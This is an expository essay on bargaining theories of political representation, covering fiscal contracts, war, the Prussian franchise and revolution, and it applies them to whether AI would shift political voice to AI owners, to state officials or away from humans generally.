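# Whether AI shifts political voice to AI owners or away from all humans: what bargaining theories of representation predict

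## How bargaining theories explain political voice

Bargaining theories of representation are explanations, mostly from political science and economic history, of why rulers share power. According to these theories, a ruler grants a say in government to people who have something the ruler needs and cannot easily seize, such as money or the willingness to fight. The theories grew out of the history of European parliaments, but they also bear on whom governments will listen to when they depend on AI.

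For AI to shift political voice, AI systems would have to become a main revenue-bearing asset, one whose earnings fund the state, as land, labour and oil have done. They might also become a main coercive asset, a source of organised force, through surveillance systems and autonomous weapons. Most governments still rely heavily on their citizens for taxes and staff their armies and police with people. If that changed, taxpayers and soldiers would lose much of their bargaining power. It would most obviously pass to AI owners, the people and firms who hold legal title to frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day), to the computing power that runs them, or to the companies that hold both.

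### The shared logic

In bargaining theories, a ruler needs a resource that its holders can withhold by hiding it, moving it or declining to produce it. The ruler gives them a say in policy in exchange for their cooperation, because seizing the resource would cost more or bring in less.

The holders gain political voice, the ability to change what a government does. Voice can come from formal rights or from leverage. A group's leverage is what it can credibly withhold from a ruler, weighted by how much the ruler would miss it. A group has no leverage unless it can credibly withhold something and the ruler would miss it. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) shows this precisely with a small game that reworks a well-known scheme by the economist Albert Hirschman.

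The game starts after a government has taken some benefit from a citizen, with a value set at 1. The citizen can leave, put up with the loss, or complain. Leaving covers more than emigration: moving money abroad, working less and voting for another party all count. It is worth E to her. Putting up with the loss is worth 0, and complaining costs her c. If she stays, the government gains L from her continued taxes, investment or support. (Clark and colleagues call the complaint "voice", a narrower sense of the word than political voice.)

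They solve the game backwards, starting with the citizen's last choice. If she has complained and the government has ignored her, she leaves only if E is greater than 0. If it isn't, the government can foresee that she will stay whatever happens, so it keeps both the benefit and the citizen and has no reason to give way. If E is greater than 0, the government can either return the benefit and keep her, which is worth L, or keep the benefit and lose her, which is worth 1. It gives way only if L is greater than 1.

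| | The government needs her more than the benefit (L > 1) | The government does not (L ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **She can credibly leave (E > 0)** | It gives way if she complains | It keeps the benefit and she leaves |
| **She cannot (E ≤ 0)** | It keeps the benefit and she puts up with it | It keeps the benefit and she puts up with it |

The top left cell has one exception: if leaving is attractive enough, or complaining dear enough, she goes without bothering to complain.

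Clark and colleagues use East Germany as an example of a government that depended on its citizens but could ignore them until 1989, because they had no credible way to withhold anything from it. For decades most observers thought the regime was fairly independent of its population. Then in May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and people who had seemed loyal filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The regime gave in and opened the Berlin Wall.

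This logic applies whether the people who can leave are many or few. In another of Clark and colleagues' cases, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 looked after the technically sophisticated industries whose skilled people could go elsewhere, and preyed on the general population. Clark and colleagues argue that development tends to enlarge the group that governments look after, because it gives more people skills and assets that they can move. A technology that left fewer people with such skills and assets should shrink that group.

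Bargaining theories must also explain why a ruler who already accommodates a useful group would limit the state's freedom to act by granting that group representation, meaning a formal, standing share in political decisions, such as a vote or a seat in an assembly. A common answer, which Clark and colleagues adopt, is that the group worries about the future. A ruler who needs its money this year may not need it in ten years, and would then have little reason to keep earlier promises. Investors who expect this may pull out now. An assembly with real powers makes the promises more believable, and so keeps their money in the country.

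### Revenue and war

Fiscal-contract theory is the branch in which the resource is tax revenue or credit. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that governments seeking revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the citizens they want to tax, and that citizens may get a better bargain the more mobile their assets are. Clark and colleagues' tax version of their game shows why, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an investor earns 100 a year and the government raises her tax from 20 to 40. She could net 70 a year elsewhere, so she would stay at the old rate, which leaves her 80, but move at the new one, which leaves her 60. If she objects and the government backs down, it collects 20 every year from then on. If it refuses, it collects 40 once and then nothing. It therefore backs down if it values next year's money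 at least half as much as this year's. If her wealth were in land, she could not move it, and the government would keep the tax at 40.

In the bellicist branch of bargaining theory, war drives rulers to trade rights for soldiers and money. Its best-known source is the sociologist Charles Tilly. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) argues that European rulers fought to check their rivals and extracted the men, arms, food, transport and cash they needed from the people under them. Where ordinary people resisted hard, authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Resistance did much more when part of the ruling class joined in. The gentry's mobilisation against Charles I, for example, changed English institutions far more than any of the rebellions under the Tudors had. Unlike investors, peasants and conscripts mostly could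 not threaten to leave, but they could make themselves hard to rule. Tilly offered the essay as an argument to test, and wrote that it came with "no evidence worthy of the name".

Seventeenth-century England illustrates both branches. Wealth was shifting from great landowners, whose crops the crown could count, to wool producers, merchants and financiers, whose assets it could not easily find or tax. Monarchs still needed money to keep power at home and wage war abroad. Drawing on Bates and Lien, Clark and colleagues argue that predation stopped working and the crown had to attend to a larger part of society, which helps explain the rise of representative government around the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The war that began that year also laid the foundation of England's national debt, as Tilly notes, so the state began to need willing lenders as well as taxpayers.

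Historians and political scientists dispute this story, most sharply over England. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) argues that it gets the origins of parliament backwards. Medieval English kings called parliaments from a position of strength. They ordered nobles to attend, penalised those who stayed away, and ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full powers to bind the people at home. Representation was therefore a duty to the crown before it became a right. In France, local groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes. They resisted the crown's demands, and no nationwide system of representation took hold.

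This is a serious objection to bargaining as an account of how parliaments began. It weakens the theories less as a guide to AI, because most of the states in question already have parliaments, and Boucoyannis allows that bargaining may be key in later stages, when institutions survive, widen or add rights. But her finding about taxation also applies to AI. Nobles had a reason to organise through parliament and limit the crown because the crown could tax them, and where it could not, assemblies withered. By the same reasoning, AI owners whom the state cannot tax might have little use for representative institutions, contrary to a simple picture of owners buying their way into government.

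### Formal rights and influence

In a democracy, dependence on AI could give AI owners more weight in decisions on tax, regulation, energy or procurement, but everyone's formal political rights would probably stay the same. Owners who are citizens already have one vote each, like everybody else, and their firms have none. No bargain is needed to bring these owners into the electorate, and it is hard to imagine a modern parliament giving them extra ballots or reserved seats.

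Owners of capital already have this kind of influence, which Clark and colleagues attribute to mobility. Even a government that needs workers and investors equally will tend to favour investors, because money crosses borders more easily than people do. They suggest that mobility also explains why the US government rescued the banks quickly in the 2008 crisis but was slower and more reluctant to help the car makers. This single case illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it, because there are other possible explanations, such as the wider economic damage that a banking collapse would have caused.

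Influence of this sort is also hard to see. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If the government needs the citizen and knows that she can leave, it never takes the benefit, so she never has to complain. The most powerful groups should then be among the quietest. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen". The result depends on both sides knowing whether the government needs the citizen and whether she can leave. When citizens are unsure how much the government needs them, some complain and are ignored. Even so, the result gives a reason not to measure the political voice of AI owners by what they spend on lobbying. Heavy lobbying may mean that a firm is powerful, or that it does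 not expect to get its way without asking.

### Gradual disempowerment and three possible outcomes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the best-known application of these ideas to AI, argues that humans in general, not just those outside a new elite, could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. It holds that states, economies and cultures have served human interests tolerably well largely because they could not run without human participation. For the state, it relies directly on bargaining theory, citing Tilly and the example of rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on oil or similar income. In the future it describes, people still vote, but high-level decisions are "disconnected from citizens and even politicians."

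Later writers have often adopted the part about citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that states which draw most of their revenue from AI capital will lose their incentive to attend to citizens' needs, again by analogy with oil states. It overstates the analogy by counting Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is true of neither. Citizens need not be poor for bargaining theory to hold. The theory is that a government with its own income can ignore people, though it may still choose to be generous. Citizens could also lose influence without humans as a whole losing it, because if a government stops needing its taxpayers, other people may gain the influence that taxpayers lose.

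Who that somebody is separates three outcomes.

Voice could move to AI owners only if the state needs what AI produces (L > 1 in the game) and the owners can withhold it by moving their operations, cutting investment or refusing service (E > 0), while ordinary citizens fail to meet one or both conditions.

Voice could instead move to those who run the state. This happens if officials can tax or seize the earnings of AI without the owners' consent, or if the state owns the AI systems. Force matters as much as money, because dictators now need a coalition of supporters to administer the country and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can desert them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that this check disappears if AI systems that obey the dictator can do the supporters' work.

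Alternatively, all humans could lose effective control. Owners would keep their shares and ministers would keep their offices, but neither could do much to change what AI-run firms and agencies did. This outcome, general human loss, is the strong form of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish it from the usual worry about a small group of powerful humans, and argue that AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

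Rule by AI owners and rule by state officials are both forms of power concentration, in which a few humans hold most political power and the rest hold little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as different patterns with similar results for everyone else. The difference still matters for prediction, because which one occurs depends on whether owners can resist a government that wants what they have. Power concentration follows fairly directly from bargaining theories, because in these theories some people always either hold the resource or rule without having to ask for it. Concluding that all humans would lose political voice requires a further argument for why the people who own or command the AI would be unable to direct it.

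## Who gains a voice when rulers need revenue

A government that lives on taxes depends more on some taxpayers than others, because some pay far more and some could stop paying far more easily. Bates and Lien built a model to work out which taxpayers end up influencing policy. They used ordinary market economics to study how particular sections of business come to control what the state does, a theme they thought Marxist writers had developed most clearly. The model also predicts who will bear a new tax.

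### Tax at risk

A much simpler version, with two groups and invented numbers, is enough to show how mobility combines with the size of a group's tax bill. (It is a sketch of the logic, not Bates and Lien's own equations.) Suppose that workers and owners disagree about a policy, p, which can lie anywhere from 0, what workers want, to 1, what owners want. Workers would pay T₁ in tax if they got their way, and owners would pay T₂ if they got theirs. As policy moves away from what a group wants, the group withdraws some of its tax. The shares that workers and owners withdraw when the other side gets everything are m₁ and m₂. The government's revenue, R, is then:

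R = T₁(1 − m₁p²) + T₂(1 − m₂(1 − p)²)

The squares mean that a small disappointment costs the government little and a large one costs it much more. A government that wants only revenue will choose the policy p* that makes R as large as possible:

p* = T₂m₂ / (T₁m₁ + T₂m₂)

Each group's influence on policy is therefore proportional to its leverage, T times m, where T is the tax it pays and m is the share it can withdraw.

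Suppose the government collects 100 in tax, 75 from workers and 25 from owners. Workers can withdraw 10 per cent of what they pay, and owners can withdraw 40 per cent. Automation then shifts income from wages to profits, so workers pay 20 and owners pay 80.

| | Tax paid | Share they can withdraw | Tax at risk | Weight in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers before automation** | 75 | 10% | 7.5 | 43% |
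| **Owners before automation** | 25 | 40% | 10 | 57% |
| **Workers after automation** | 20 | 10% | 2 | 6% |
| **Owners after automation** | 80 | 40% | 32 | 94% |

Even before automation, owners had slightly more leverage than workers, though they paid only a quarter of the tax. After automation, they have far more. Before automation, a government that gave owners everything they wanted would collect 92.5, and it could raise that to 95.7 by compromising with workers. After automation, it would collect 98 by giving owners everything, and the best compromise would add only 0.1.

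Even if workers became mobile enough to withdraw all of the 20 they pay in tax, owners would still have more leverage because they could withdraw 32. If owners instead became less mobile and could withdraw less than 2.5 per cent of their tax, they would have less leverage than workers despite paying four times as much.

The exact weights depend on the squares in the formula. If each group withdrew tax in proportion to its disappointment, the government would side entirely with whichever group had more at risk, and owners would have got everything even before automation. The sketch also treats tax bills as fixed, whereas mobile owners may take their better terms as lower taxes. The government would then have less to lose by disappointing them. If they bargained their 80 down to 10, only 4 would be at risk. The sketch also assumes that the government wants only money, whereas an elected government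 also wants votes, and workers have more of those than owners do.

### Merchants and lenders

The political scientist Margaret Levi also starts from a ruler who wants as much revenue as possible. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), she adds that collecting taxes by force alone is expensive. Rulers do better when people pay more or less willingly because they think the government keeps its side of the deal and other people are paying too. Levi calls this compliance "quasi-voluntary" because the government still punishes those who refuse. Rulers' need for willing payment gives some leverage to people who could never move abroad, because they can pay late, hide income or make the tax collector's work harder.

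In practice, rulers who bargained over revenue mostly bargained with small groups. Levi argued that English monarchs had to make concessions that French monarchs did not, because the English monarchs had a weaker bargaining position. Boucoyannis disputes this. Either way, the king bargained mainly with nobles, landed gentry and prosperous townsmen. *Medieval representative assemblies* lists clergy, nobility and burghers as the three orders with representation in western Europe. Peasants made up most of the population but, with few exceptions, had no representation.

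Burghers are the best case for the fiscal contract, because they had money and, at first, no place in the king's council. *War, Trade, and the Roots of Representative Governance* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2021) treats the right to govern a town as something that rulers sold. The king's asking price fell when a war left him short of cash, and merchants bid more as trade made them richer. When they outbid the local nobles and met the king's price, their town became a self-governing commune.

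The merchants were paying for protection from tax collectors and lords. Kings who lacked officials of their own sold the right to collect taxes to outsiders, who then extracted as much as they could. Lords charged arbitrary tolls or took what they wanted. In 1074 the archbishop of Cologne seized a merchant's ship for his own use, and the merchant organised a revolt that led to a commune. A charter could bind a king because towns often won the right to build walls and borrow money, which made them harder to take back.

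Communes also collected taxes for the king. When he wanted extra money for a war, he needed their cooperation, and a single meeting was easier than negotiating with each town separately. Kings therefore added town representatives to their existing councils of nobles. Cox and colleagues tested this account on 145 Italian towns and 37 European monarchies between 1000 and 1599. Towns were more likely to become communes if they had recently been close to a war and were well placed for trade. Parliaments with urban members appeared only after communes did, and were more likely in monarchies that were at war and had towns with good trading prospects.

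Tax collection and seats were also linked in England. *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2017) covers 554 medieval English towns. Merchant towns were especially likely to win the right to collect their own taxes and enforce the law, and towns with that right were much more likely than similar towns without it to be summoned directly to Parliament.

Most townspeople gained little from this. According to Cox and colleagues, merchant elites dominated the new councils and courts and used them to exploit the craft guilds, keep out competitors and charge tolls of their own. The political scientist David Stasavage found in 2014 that self-governing cities grew faster than others at first but more slowly later. He attributed the slower growth to ruling groups shutting out newcomers.

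Revenue explains who got into parliaments better than it explains why parliaments met. Broadstreet's *Medieval Institutions* reports that at most a third of the English Parliament's meetings before 1350 concerned tax, and only 15 per cent in the two decades before the Model Parliament of 1295. It puts more weight on justice and royal power. Cox and colleagues partly accept this kind of objection. They note that some towns did not want a seat, because it brought new taxes, and that the king had to press them to attend. They also agree with Boucoyannis that parliaments were unlikely where the ruler was too weak. In the Duchy of Milan, for example, the towns were strong enough to stop the duke from setting up an assembly.

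Taxpayers worried about the ruler's next demand, but lenders wanted a parliament because they had already handed over their money and might not get it back. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, centres on this problem in its account of England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had forced people to lend and then delayed repayment. After 1688 the crown could not raise taxes without Parliament, which met regularly and whose members owned property. Lenders became more confident of repayment, and government debt grew more than tenfold within a decade.

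Stasavage argues that a parliament reassures lenders only if they, or people with similar interests, have enough power in it. In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), he traces the crown's credit after 1688 partly to the Whigs, the party with closer ties to government creditors. In *States of Credit* (2011), he finds that European city-states could generally borrow earlier and more cheaply than larger territorial states. Their assemblies could meet often because members did not have far to travel. Merchants who lent to the city frequently ran these assemblies and so, in effect, supervised their own loans.

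Rulers could also benefit from this dependence. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network cites Plutarch's story of Eumenes, a Macedonian general who borrowed from his rivals to give them a stake in his survival. English magnates who had lent to the crown likewise had reason to support taxes high enough to repay them. So AI owners who lent to a government might want it to tax other people effectively.

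### When mobile owners do not want a parliament

Capital became more mobile in Latin America in the second half of the twentieth century, as it had in seventeenth-century England, but Latin American parliaments often failed to gain power. *Democratic spillovers* (Silve 2015) attributes the difference to whom an assembly would have represented. In Europe, the first representative bodies reflected the distribution of wealth. In Latin America, a stronger legislature would have represented the general population, so the owners of mobile capital distrusted it and dealt informally with governments instead. They still got lower taxes on capital and better protection of property, and some autocratic regimes became stronger.

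Silve's model shows how the result can reverse. People can pay a fixed cost to enter a ruling elite, which taxes the modern part of the economy and shares the proceeds. If ordinary people can move their work or assets abroad, the elite has to keep taxes down, and over time more people may become rich enough to join it. If only the elite can move, mobility makes the regime narrower, because the elite can raise taxes on everyone else while keeping its own wealth safe abroad.

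Mobile wealth may lead to representative government when its owners are outside the government and want a way in. AI owners who already had close ties to ministers could get most of what they wanted without strengthening a parliament in which everyone else also had a voice. This is a problem for anyone who takes Bates and Lien to mean that mobile wealth leads to representative government regardless of who owns it.

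### Representation as protection from the state

People with property may demand representation even when the ruler does not need to ask for their money. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that many democracies began this way. As manufacturers, merchants and professionals grew richer, they had more to lose to a state controlled by others, often an established landed elite. They pushed for a more open political system so that the government could not tax them at will or take their property.

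Ansell and Samuels think that rising groups usually have more to fear from those who already run the state than from poor voters. This challenges a well-known view that the rich resist democracy because poor voters would redistribute their wealth. Their evidence is that countries were more likely to democratise where incomes were unequal, which in a developing economy often reflects new industrial wealth, and less likely where a few people owned most of the land.

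In the fiscal contract, the ruler asks taxpayers for money and gives them influence in return. In Ansell and Samuels's account, the rising group demands influence because the state can hurt it. The two theories can therefore make different predictions about the same owner. Someone whose wealth is in a factory that cannot move has little bargaining power with Bates and Lien's ruler, who can tax the factory anyway. In Ansell and Samuels's account, the same person has an especially strong reason to demand a say in how the state uses its power.

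However, rising groups that want representation also need allies, organisation or some way to make rulers worse off if they refuse. The owner of a large data centre might be in the factory owner's position. But in a country with a working parliament and independent courts, such an owner already has much of the protection that nineteenth-century industrialists sought, and would be more likely to press for tighter limits on seizure or regulation than for a new kind of vote.

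### Votes weighted by tax in Prussia

From 1849 to 1918, Prussia gave men's votes more weight if they paid more tax. This system, the three-class franchise, applied to elections for the lower house of parliament. Men aged 24 or over could vote if they had paid tax the year before. Officials ranked them by the direct taxes they paid and counted down from the top until they reached a third of the total tax. These men formed the first class. The men who paid the next third formed the second class, and the remaining voters formed the third. Each class chose the same number of delegates, and the delegates elected the members of parliament.

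The first class contained fewer than 5 per cent of voters on average. *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise* (Becker and Hornung, 2020) reports that each of them had about 17.5 times the voting power of a man in the third class. Anyone who paid a third of the local tax could fill a class alone. The best-known example is Alfred Krupp, the Essen steel manufacturer. As the only first-class voter in his ward, he had as much say in choosing its delegates as all the third-class voters together. Men like Krupp could also influence how the lower classes voted, because voting was by show of hands and first-class voters often employed lower-class ones.

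A man's voting class depended on how his tax payment ranked among his neighbours'. In one ward in the Rhineland in 1861, three men each paid 270 thalers. Two went into the first class, while the third joined ten others in the second. In 1903 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, voted in the third class because he lived in the ward with the highest tax base in Berlin.

Historians have usually described the franchise as a tool of the Junkers, the landowning nobility. Becker and Hornung tested this view using all 329 roll-call votes they could find from the lower house between 1867 and 1903. Their statistical method places MPs near each other if they tend to vote the same way, so the researchers did not have to decide which side of each vote was liberal. The main dimension ran from liberal to conservative. Prussian liberals of the time favoured low taxes, free markets and industrial growth.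 Becker and Hornung then compared the positions of 1,903 MPs with how unequally the franchise distributed votes in their constituencies.

MPs from constituencies with more unequal voting were more liberal. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of voting inequality shifted an MP about 20 per cent of the way toward the liberal end. Unequal land ownership had the opposite effect, which fits the usual story about the Junkers.

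Becker and Hornung's explanation is that industrial growth raised factory owners' incomes and therefore their tax bills, which moved them into the higher classes. Two further results support this. The link between unequal voting and liberal MPs was much stronger in the quarter of constituencies with the highest share of large firms. Once they controlled for the number of Protestants, unequal voting had no clear relationship with how MPs voted on religion, an issue that did not divide rich and poor in the same way.

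The evidence is indirect, because Becker and Hornung do not know who the first-class voters were in each constituency. Their main set of local characteristics also explains only 11 per cent of the variation in how liberal MPs were. They tried to rule out other features of industrial areas as the cause. The size of the first class depended heavily on how much tax the richest local taxpayer happened to pay, so they used only the differences in voting inequality that this produced and got a similar result.

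They also examined five important votes. The last column of the table shows how much more likely an MP was to take the liberal side if voting in his constituency was one standard deviation more unequal, a typical difference between constituencies.

| Vote | Liberal position | Result | Increase in liberal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School fees, 1869** | Keep public primary schools free | Liberals won, 202 to 134 | 12 points |
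| **County government, 1870** | Let local bodies, rather than the king, choose a new type of official | Liberals won, 185 to 164 | 20 points |
| **Railways, 1879** | Stop the state from buying private railway companies | Liberals lost, 155 to 226 | 2 points, not statistically significant |
| **Income tax, 1891** | Allow a larger deduction for investment in joint-stock companies | Liberals lost, 160 to 184 | 14 points |
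| **Rhine–Elbe canal, 1899** | Build a section of the canal | Liberals lost, 209 to 212 | 16 points |

The railway result became statistically significant when Becker and Hornung accounted for more local differences. On the whole, the large taxpayers' votes favoured private business, investors and better transport. Conservatives opposed the canal because it would have exposed eastern landowners to competition from cheap imported grain. But free schooling helped workers as well as employers who wanted an educated workforce, so the industrialists' extra votes did not always work against poorer people.

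Those extra votes did not give industrialists control of the state either. They lost three of these five divisions, and a law also needed the approval of the king and an appointed upper house. Workers fared much worse, and the Social Democrats did not win a seat in the lower house until 1908.

The Prussian case tests only part of the fiscal contract. The king imposed the constitution, so taxpayers did not bargain for their places in the three classes. A man's vote also depended on how much he paid (T in the earlier example), regardless of whether he could stop paying (m). The case still shows how political voice can move when the source of revenue changes. Landowners paid enough to fill the upper classes when the system began, but as industry grew, factory owners took many of their places under the same rule.

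Becker and Hornung cite the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt's work on a 1912 parliamentary vote on abolishing the three-class system. MPs from areas with very unequal land ownership were more likely to defend the system, while income inequality made no such difference. Resistance to equal voting therefore seems to have come from landed wealth in particular, which also bears on Ansell and Samuels's argument.

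### What would have to hold for AI owners

AI owners would have to gain influence without the extra votes that Krupp had. For the Bates and Lien result to apply in full, all of the following would have to be true:

- The government needs more revenue than it can easily raise from other taxpayers, borrowing or assets of its own.
- AI earnings supply a large part of that revenue, and the owners actually pay tax on them.
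- Owners can move the earnings, hide them or stop producing them, and would be better off doing so than accepting a policy they dislike.
- The government cannot cheaply seize the AI systems or tax the earnings wherever they go.
- The government cares enough about future revenue to give up a quick gain now, and knows that the owners' threat is real.
- Owners want roughly the same policies, or can agree on what to ask for.
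- No group that wants something different has comparable leverage, whether through tax, force or elections.

If all this held, governments would increasingly shape taxes, energy supply, regulation and public contracts to suit AI owners. Other businesses might not benefit, let alone the public. Medieval merchants used self-government against their competitors as well as against predatory lords, and dominant AI firms could likewise favour rules that made it hard for new firms to enter. AI owners might have less influence on matters that did not affect their earnings, as Prussia's large taxpayers apparently did on religion.

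## Who gains a voice when rulers need force

The people who supply a government with force have leverage that taxpayers lack, because they can leave it defenceless by refusing to obey, or replace it by changing sides. Taxpayers who stop paying make it poorer. Bargaining theories use this difference to explain why some rulers shared power with people who could fight. It also explains why some of those people took power without bargaining.

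### From war to bargaining

Tilly's fullest account is *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which extends his 1985 essay over a thousand years of European history. In both, a ruler at war demands men, supplies and money from his subjects, and many resist. Crushing them ties up troops and ruins people he will need to tax later, so he usually mixes force with concessions, such as confirming a town's privileges, hearing petitions, or letting an assembly approve the tax. The concessions often outlast the war, and so do the offices that collect the money. The next war starts the process again on a larger scale.

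Who got concessions depended on which resources the ruler could find nearby. Russia and Brandenburg had few rich towns but many landlords with power over peasants. Their rulers took men and grain from the peasants with the landlords' help, and in return gave the landlords posts in the army and administration and let them treat their serfs as they liked. Tilly calls this a coercion-intensive path. Venice, Genoa and the Dutch Republic were rich in capital, and their merchants could pay for fleets and hired soldiers and largely ran the government themselves. France and England had both landlords and merchants, and their rulers bargained with both. In the long run, France and England could raise more soldiers than the merchant republics and pay for them more easily than the landlord states, so other states copied them or lost to them.

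Tilly also divides this history into rough periods. The groups that gained changed with the way rulers raised their armies:

| Period | Main source of force | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| **Before about 1400** | Vassals, feudal levies and town militias | Lords and self-governing towns |
| **1400 to 1700** | Mercenaries, whom rulers hired through contractors and paid with loans | Military contractors, lenders and the assemblies that voted taxes |
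| **1700 to 1850** | Standing armies and navies of the state's own subjects | A wider range of subjects, who could ask for something in return |
| **After 1850** | Specialised forces under mainly civilian governments | Voters and people who relied on public services |

Rulers have less need to bargain with their own people if they can get the means to fight from somewhere else. In 1985, Tilly worried that great powers were having this effect by supplying arms and military organisation to the governments of poor countries. He thought this helped to explain why soldiers dominated so many newly independent states.

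### Mass armies and the vote

Ordinary men fought in Europe's wars for centuries before they gained much political voice, perhaps partly because rulers did not need very many of them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that the railway changed this. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but their food had to come by cart or from the surrounding countryside. An army of a million would have stripped the area of food and starved. Trains could bring men, food and ammunition quickly enough to keep such an army in the field, and governments that wanted one had to recruit from most of society.

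Onorato and colleagues collected 443 observations of army size from thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, each covering one country in one year of war. They looked for changes after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when railways first played a major part in a military campaign; and 1970, when modern cruise missiles were becoming available.

| | Change in average wartime army | Change in share of population in the armed forces |
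|---|---|---|
| **After 1789** | No clear change | No clear change |
| **After 1859** | About 2 million more | 2.1 percentage points higher |
| **After 1970** | About 1.2 million fewer | 2 percentage points lower |

The average share in the eighteenth century was 1.6 per cent. The rise after 1859 more than doubled it, and the fall after 1970 returned it to roughly that level. The French Revolution of 1789 did not make armies much larger across the great powers, which is surprising because many scholars credit its idea of a "nation in arms" with creating the mass army. Tilly also places the shift to armies of citizens in this period, and the Revolution may have changed who served and why.

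Dates alone could mislead, so Onorato and colleagues also compared countries by the length of their railways. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Other research they cite shows that governments expecting war tended to take over existing railways and did not build more track, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because governments that wanted large armies built more railways. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and missiles arrived alongside nuclear weapons and other new technology that could also have made large armies less useful.

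The study explains the size of armies but leaves open whether army size led to soldiers gaining the vote. A side result suggests a link. During wars, democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population into uniform than other great powers did, after accounting for wealth, population and railways. This may be because citizens with a vote are more willing to fight, or because countries that needed many soldiers were more likely to become democracies.

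Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that conscripts have leverage because the state can force them to serve but can't so easily force them to fight well. Officers cannot watch everyone in a battle, and a conscript with no stake in the outcome may hold back.

In their model, a rich elite governs and the poorer majority serves in the army. The country wins a war only if enough citizens fight hard, which is a burden to them. If it loses, the enemy takes a share of everyone's income from then on. The elite can offer the citizens money or the vote. A promise of money is weak because the elite may stop paying when peace comes. The vote lets citizens set taxes themselves.

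The elite's offer to soldiers depends on how much it would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it offers nothing. If it would lose a great deal, soldiers can believe its promise of money, because breaking it would leave the country without willing soldiers in the next war. If the loss would be moderate, the elite wants to win but cannot make a believable promise of money, so it extends the vote. Governments rarely rewrite the constitution during a war, so soldiers must usually trust the elite to deliver democracy afterwards. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that the elite would keep its promise because another war is likely to come soon, and soldiers it had cheated would not fight in it.

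Ticchi and Vindigni support this with historical cases. Austria and Sweden introduced universal suffrage in 1918, Germany and the Netherlands in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. They suggest that women gained the vote partly because women had replaced men in factories. But Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War. Although they kept troops ready and feared invasion, their governments had no men returning from combat to reward with the vote. The end of a war can also bring revolution in a neighboring country or economic collapse, and either might frighten an elite into reform. Some researchers doubt that war helps democracy. Lara Zwittlinger of the University of Salzburg argues in *Democracy in the Trenches* that involvement in war makes autocracies more resilient and weakens democracies.

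Ticchi and Vindigni limit their theory to mass armies of conscripts. They cite the political scientist Brian Downing, who argued that the wars of early modern Europe wiped out parliaments across the Continent, but they see no conflict with their theory because professional soldiers fought those wars. If machines did most of the fighting, a government would still need force but, as in those wars, would have little reason to offer ordinary people anything for it.

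### The threat of revolt

People who never join an army can still use force against their government. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rich elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century mainly because of the threat of revolution. Poorer voters were likely to raise taxes on the rich, but the poor had little reason to trust an elite that kept power and promised to pay them off instead. The threat of revolution comes and goes, for instance with a slump or a lost war, and the poor knew that the rich would have every reason to stop paying once it passed.

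In an invented example, four-fifths of the population are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the other fifth earn 300. The state can tax at most 30 per cent, because at higher rates people would move their work and wealth out of its reach. If it taxes at that rate and shares the revenue equally, a poor person ends up with 65 and a rich person with 240. If the poor revolt, they always win and take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys 52 per cent of the economy, so each poor person ends up with 60 a year. People value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount.

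In a year when the poor could revolt, they would compare these prospects:

| Prospect | Value to each poor person |
|---|---|
| **The rich never share anything** | 500 |
| **The rich share as much as they can whenever revolt threatens, one year in ten** | 529 |
| **Revolution** | 600 |
| **The rich share as much as they can whenever revolt threatens, three years in four** | 616 |
| **The poor have the vote and set taxes every year** | 650 |

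If revolt threatens only one year in ten, payments worth 529 will not stop a revolution worth 600. The vote will, and the rich would much rather live in a democracy than lose everything. If revolt threatens three years in four, the rich can keep the peace with payments and hold on to power. So a poor majority that is nearly always ready to revolt may get money and no vote. (Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to their paper. These figures come directly from the model's assumptions about what each side receives.)

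Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, delayed full democracy until 1919. The German elite responded to the left with a welfare state, while Britain and France, whose workers were less organised, extended the vote earlier. Ticchi and Vindigni's model gives a similar result for soldiers. In both models, people gain formal rights when an elite needs their cooperation badly but may not need it for long. If a government expected to depend on an AI firm indefinitely, the firm could count on continued payment and would have less reason to ask for formal rights.

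British evidence for the theory includes a statement by the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said when he introduced the reform that became law in 1832, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The next major reform, in 1867, followed riots in Hyde Park the year before and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Some historians credit party competition instead, because the Conservatives under Disraeli passed the 1867 act and may have hoped to win the new voters' support. But the party lost the next election, and Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act added far more voters in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, than in the counties, where they were strong.

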